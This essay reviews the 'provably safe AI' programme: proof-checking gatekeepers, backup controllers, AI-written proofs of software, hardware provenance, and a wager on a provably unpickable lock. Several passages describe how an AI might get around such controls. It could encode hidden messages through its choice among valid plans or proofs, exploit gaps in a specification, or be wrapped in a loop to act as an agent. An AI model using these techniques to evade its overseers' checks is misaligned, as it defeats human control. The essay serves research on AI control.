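
In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark used binary addition to show that a computer can do the extraction automatically, at least for an algorithm that loops over digits and carries. But addition has a short, exact method and an exact definition of the right answer. Nobody knows of a comparably short program for translation, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that machine-learned translators outperform anything people know how to code.

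Later work has stayed close to the toy example. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a method that recovers readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to check whether a small circuit inside a transformer makes the same decisions as a reference program, but explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

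Tegmark suggested in his talk that most of a large model's parameters store facts, so researchers could move the facts into a database and prove properties of the much smaller part that does the computation. This would leave less to verify, but when safety depends on a fact, such as whether a compound is poisonous, the proof would have to assume that the database is correct.

One way to extract a network's knowledge is to have the AI explain itself in code, much as scientists write down a law of motion. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this may take an AGI, since humans are the only species that can do it fairly well, and some researchers think waiting for one would be too late. They suggested having another AI study the network from outside instead, with access to every weight. They hoped this would become possible sooner, but gave no argument that a less intelligent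 system could do it.

### Keeping the network behind a gatekeeper

Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers is unlikely to be practical. He proposes leaving the large network unverified and checking only its output. The checker, or gatekeeper, is a simple program that sits between the AI and whatever the AI might affect.

People first write the task and the safety requirements in a formal language, along with a model of the equipment. The AI can then run any computation, but it must submit a proof that the resulting program or plan meets the requirements. The gatekeeper passes the program or plan to the equipment only if the proof is valid. An AI that can't supply a proof, Omohundro wrote, "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The size of the network no longer matters, because the gatekeeper checks only the proof.

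Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a way to avoid proving that a plan is safe forever. The AI stays in control only while a simple, verified backup controller could still recover the situation. Suppose an AI controls the flow into a water tank 10 metres deep, and the level can rise by at most 2 metres a minute. The backup controller opens a drain, which takes a minute to start working and then always lowers the level. If the AI acts for one more minute before the backup takes over, the level may rise by 4 metres before the drain works. This check doesn't require predicting what the AI will do, because it assumes the level rises as fast as it can. At 5 metres the AI may continue, since the worst case is 9. At 7 metres the worst case is 11, so the backup takes over at once, and the level peaks at no more than 9.

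The arrangement requires a safe state that a simple controller can reach in time. A tank has such a state, but there may be none once a virus has escaped or someone has read a persuasive message. Ammann intends her approach for systems too dangerous to deal with directly, but she excludes any AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because it might act in ways that the world model leaves out.

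A plan can also meet every stated safety rule and still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, an AI can communicate 10 bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann would therefore require a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where such a proof is too hard, she would settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

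The one-bit limit applies to each question, so a thousand questions could let through a thousand bits. The gatekeeper would also have to discard each proof after checking it, because the same fact usually has many proofs and the AI could encode a message in its choice among them. Few practical tasks have just one answer. Renaming a variable, for example, gives a different program that works equally well. People could ask for the shortest program, and the first alphabetically if several tie, but then the AI would have to prove that no shorter program works, which may be far harder than proving that its own does.

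### Would a gated AI be worth using?

A participant in the discussion with Omohundro thought Omohundro's rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use, even after a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would happily use explicit software where it can, but he expects that some tasks will remain whose risks people must handle in another way.

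Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because the network can work behind the gatekeeper, and this meets part of the objection. The burden may be modest for a machine with a narrow job, such as a DNA synthesiser that accepts only approved sequences, and Ammann points out that developers can reuse a world model and specification when they change the AI. The burden is much greater for an assistant that answers questions or works through other people's websites. A company that gated such a product would probably lose customers to one that didn't, so the plan needs laws that bind both. Tegmark and Omohundro did propose compulsory checks in all sufficiently powerful hardware, which would address the competition but require political agreement.

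Omohundro also claimed that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns proved solutions could solve any problem people want solved just as well. That claim is too strong, because much valuable work, such as advising a patient or editing a novel, has no formal specification. The gatekeeper only needs a definition of unacceptable harm, not of good work, so an engineer could let an AI design an engine part without formalising everything that makes a part good. With medical advice, even the harm is hard to define. Ammann's uniqueness proof needs even more, a specification so complete that only one answer fits. Her tightest limit on what an AI can communicate therefore works mainly for mathematics and similarly exact problems.

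Hatfield-Dodds also objected that only a "trivial for-loop", an instruction to repeat, separates an AI tool that merely answers questions from an agent. Someone can ask the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, run the commands and ask again. This is a serious problem if the gatekeeper is only a feature of the AI product, because a user can connect the output to anything.

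Omohundro replied that this is why the checks must be built into the infrastructure. A loop gains nothing if the robot's own hardware rejects every command that lacks a valid proof. But most existing machines have no such check. He acknowledged that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, which governments can regulate, but he fears that models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of harm. Even if every machine had a check, a loop could do something dangerous by combining actions on several machines that are each harmless under that machine's rules. Preventing this would require a safety specification that covers the machines together.

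### The appeal to Gödel

Omohundro thinks Hatfield-Dodds has the implication backwards. He wrote that formal verification doesn't make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and powerful AI will probably find the flaw. This claim rests on the 2023 paper's argument from Gödel's completeness theorem.

That argument shows only that when there is no proof of safety, the axioms allow some situation in which harm occurs, but that situation may be impossible in reality. Suppose a narrow pipe limits the rise in the water tank to 1 metre a minute, but the axioms leave out the pipe. The AI could safely continue at 7 metres, since the level would reach 9 at most, but this can't be proved because the axioms permit a rise to 11. An omission can also allow a valid proof of safety for a tank that overflows, for example if the tank is open to the sky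 and the axioms ignore rain.

Even when the axioms describe a finite machine completely, a proof may be infeasible to find. A machine with just 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 states, and some properties may have no proof much shorter than checking every state. An attacker also faces a huge search, but needs to find only one flaw. The theorem can't be used to predict whether a powerful AI would find a flaw that exists. In practice, the gatekeeper will block some safe actions, either because the axioms are too weak to prove them safe or because the AI can't find the proof.

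## Will AI-written proofs reach physical systems in time?

A gatekeeper is useful only if someone can supply the proofs it requires, and supporters of provably safe AI expect AI to write nearly all of them. Dickson's fourth challenge is that this help will come too late. He grants that AI is likely to help with theorem proving, but he sees much less evidence that it will soon transform the earlier steps covered by his first three challenges, which are modeling the world, measuring it and defining harm. He concludes that major help against the gravest threats will come with artificial superintelligence, "if it comes at all", and that this will be too late.

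Dickson doesn't expect AGI to be enough, because it would only match human experts. Experts have already put millions of hours into physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, and they are still far from the models he thinks a proof would need. He therefore doubts that even several orders of magnitude more expert-level workers would be enough. But a million copies of an expert-level AI, working around the clock, would put in 24 million hours a day, so the hours already spent are weak support for his doubt. His conclusion may still be right, because expert thinking isn't the only thing in short supply. Someone has to cut and scan brain tissue to map it, and the effects of a new virus may take years to appear, however many experts study it.

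### The forecasts of 2024

Omohundro agreed that timing was the supporters' biggest challenge and described a race between AI for safety and AI for unsafe capabilities. In August 2024, he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Ammann later argued that AI would speed up modelling too. One way might be autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary text, designs or code into formal statements. Omohundro expected AI to translate all scientific and engineering knowledge this way.

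The forecast about theorem proving came true. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, with proofs that others could check independently. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), AI can now produce verified mathematics, and the questions now are what it costs, who can afford it and how to govern its reliability.

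AI's rapid progress in writing proofs is weak evidence about its ability to model physical systems, which is the part Dickson disputed. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that proof writing suits language models unusually well because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. No comparable checker exists for a model of a bridge or a virus. If an AI mistranslates an engineering manual, the resulting model may still be consistent, and proofs based on it will pass the checker. Only a careful reader or an experiment will reveal the mistake. Autoformalization also needs a text to translate, and nobody has written down what every human gene does.

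### What AI has proved about software

In November 2025, Tegmark gave another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, reporting results on two tasks. In the easier one, the AI receives a program and its specification and has to prove that the program meets the specification. The success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The harder task is vericoding, in which people write only the specification and the AI produces the code and a machine-checked proof. AI succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean.

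The checker rejects failed attempts, so an 82% success rate doesn't mean that 18% of the finished programs are faulty. But people supplied the specification in both tasks, so the figures don't measure whether AI can decide what a program ought to do. Tegmark also conjectured, without giving measurements, that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. If he is right, AI's help with modelling would grow steadily before superintelligence, contrary to what Dickson expects.

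A much larger project, on software already in use, followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of code that other programs rely on. These already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash.

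The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) describes how software converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that none of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

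EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover the 239 entry points where the tests feed data into the libraries, but not every way another program might call those libraries. They also assume a model of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, and so run different compiled code. The proofs show only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that always returned the wrong answer could meet that standard, like the program that returned |a| + |b| when asked for the larger of two numbers.

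The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports 900 times as many lines of proof for the 123 libraries. But the length of a proof is a poor measure of its worth, and the seL4 proof establishes something stronger, that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude did produce at least one proof closer to that kind. OpenNET reports that it showed that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

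Galois' *High Voltage* describes another attempt at a similarly strong result. With funding from the research organisation RAND, the project aims to prove that about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that sets up encrypted connections, are free of memory errors and follow the WireGuard protocol. At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying 1,200 lines would take a little under three person-years.

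Omohundro's optimism about proving was largely justified for software. These successes don't refute Dickson, who had conceded that AI would help with proving. In each case the specification was already available or fairly easy to state: a test must not crash, or code must follow a published standard.

### Software vulnerabilities have not disappeared

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro described what they called a potential positive scenario. In 2025, people would adapt an open model to generate verified software, feed it their existing code and documentation, and get secure replacements. "The world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear", they wrote, and chipmakers would soon do the same for hardware.

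By late 2026, AI was finding software vulnerabilities faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months of scanning important software, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). On one academic benchmark, the share of vulnerabilities that language models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

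The flaws already existed, so these numbers don't show that software became less secure, and flaws have to be found before they can be fixed. But attackers can use the same ability to find them, and a patch removes one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class. Proofs would also reduce some of the work of human reviewers, though people would still have to read the specifications. The scenario's mechanism now works on a small scale, but it hasn't brought about the rapid disappearance of flaws that the scenario predicted.

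Specialists tend to value formal verification without treating it as a complete answer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, ranks it ninth in importance. The agenda suggests using it to keep an AI agent within approved systems or to limit what data can leave a network, but acknowledges that it cannot eliminate all risks. Dougherty, who had warned that proofs don't connect a specification to the world, is most confident about pure functions, programs that turn an input into an output and affect nothing else. But in mechanical engineering, Dougherty expects an AI under enough pressure to find and exploit the gaps in any specification. Omohundro disagrees, and his plan for physical infrastructure will work only if he is right.

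### Is this the machine in the proof?

Computer chips are a natural place to start because engineers already design them in formal languages. A chip engineer told Omohundro in 2024 that formal methods could handle only small parts of a real design. One team had needed seven and a half hours of computing to prove that a circuit divides numbers correctly. The engineer doubted that AI could help prove whole systems correct before superintelligence arrived. Omohundro answered that a proof is valid however long it takes to find. Another participant added that the computation has to be done only once, and that teams can prove separate components in parallel.

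*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* provides some evidence against the engineer's doubt. One person, using consumer AI subscriptions, went from an application to a chip design ready for manufacture in five weeks, with a stated grade of verification for each layer. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other researchers could do the same.

A proof of this kind covers the design. As his fifth challenge, Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches that design. It may be wired differently, or it may have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. To find out, an inspector might need the full plans and time to take the machine apart, and that access would create its own security risks. A user can't inspect a chatbot's hardware at all when it runs on a distant server. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped for certificates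 that all parties could audit with minimal trust. Dickson thinks proofs about deployed systems would instead require intensive, continuous physical inspection, which the leading AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Omohundro's answer combines provenance records with the 2023 proposal's hardware, which erases its key when it senses tampering. If a device can still sign messages with its key, others have evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The key could also help with the distant chatbot, because the hardware could sign a statement of which program it is running. Omohundro wants the provenance records to be trustworthy and to show how each component was made, where it has been and how it has been maintained.

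This would reduce the need for repeated inspections, but someone still has to inspect the factory. A sensor that detects tampering after manufacture can't detect a backdoor built into the chip. Records have a similar weakness, because a signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has altered it, but not that the entry was true. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend their checks to chip factories and supply chains, but that moves the problem back to the machines that equip the factories. At some point people have to trust an inspection. That may be acceptable if a few well-guarded factories supply everyone, but it requires more trust than the word "proof" suggests. In 2025, engineers still had to build or stress-test many of the technologies that states would need to check compliance with AI rules.

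### The bet on an unpickable lock

The projects Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed in 2024 included a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He predicted that nobody would try to make one, or that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or that someone would pick the lock. He bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. Omohundro declined to bet because he was saying that such projects should happen, not that they would.

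Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless three conditions are met by then. There must be a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the verification must show that nobody can pick it mechanically, and someone must have manufactured at least three consistent copies. If they are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.

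If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether production took place, the outcome is neutral and each man gives half his stake to a charity they agree on. They also agreed that the design must allow at least a thousand secure keys and that lockpickers may study it in advance. The arbiter is Raemon, a member of the team behind LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion. Raemon expected to defer to a majority vote of that team.

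The negotiations showed on a small scale how hard specifications are to write. One participant asked whether using a custom-built device would count as picking. Another replied that defining "pick" is a large part of the challenge, so the arbiter should judge the definition later. A third asked about a motorised key with pressure sensors. Omohundro said that any claim of security is relative to a specified class of attackers. Even the thousand keys raise a question, because someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in less than three hours.

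Goldhaber later reported that his estimate of winning had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with physical objects to start within six months, and none had. At ten-to-one odds, he needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much improvements in AI alone might advance the project. As of July 2026, no one in the discussion had reported an attempt or a resolution of the bet.

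If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, that will be a poor sign for the wider programme, though it won't show that the lock is impossible. A lock has few moving parts, involves no biology and has a purpose anyone can understand. If more than two years pass without a serious attempt at one, power stations and drones are unlikely to follow quickly.

### The charge of vaporware

Hatfield-Dodds made a broader complaint in a 2025 comment on Ammann's essay. He called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered, and said he would love to see a demonstration project even if it meant losing his bet. Another participant agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet but thought the complaint unfair, because less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper and funders had only recently begun to support projects. The participant knew of no researcher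 in the field who had promised significant projects for 2024, and said several had deliberately chosen to work on concepts first and wait for better AI tools.

One of the funders was ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Martínez Suñé had cited as an example of a plan built on bounded risk. In 2026 the programme invited proposals for using AI-enabled formal methods in cybersecurity. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the principle behind the call, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Teams must build security-critical components fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main properties.

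One of the funded projects is Keystone, which includes researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. They plan to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A flaw there could let an attacker shut down the service, or expose one customer's queries to another who shares the same processor. This would help protect AI infrastructure, but as of November 2026 the project had only recently begun, and it concerns software rather than physical machines.

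The proofs about the 123 libraries are the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds had asked for, so it is no longer fair to call the software part of the proposal vaporware. The charge is still fair for the physical part. The 2024 paper also aimed to guarantee what an AI does in the world, and a proof about a library doesn't do that.

Even with working tools, people would have to replace an enormous amount of equipment. AI can rewrite a program in hours, but someone still has to install a new controller in each power station. One reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay estimated that their plan would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The reader accepted this but was more worried about changing how people behave and upgrading physical infrastructure.

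Omohundro thinks programmers won't need to learn formal verification, only to see that it matters and have an AI do it. But he predicted that society would begin the necessary rebuilding only after large-scale AI attacks had caused destruction, so he wants detailed plans ready for that moment. On that timetable, the proofs would come too late to prevent the first disasters and could help only if people were still able to rebuild.
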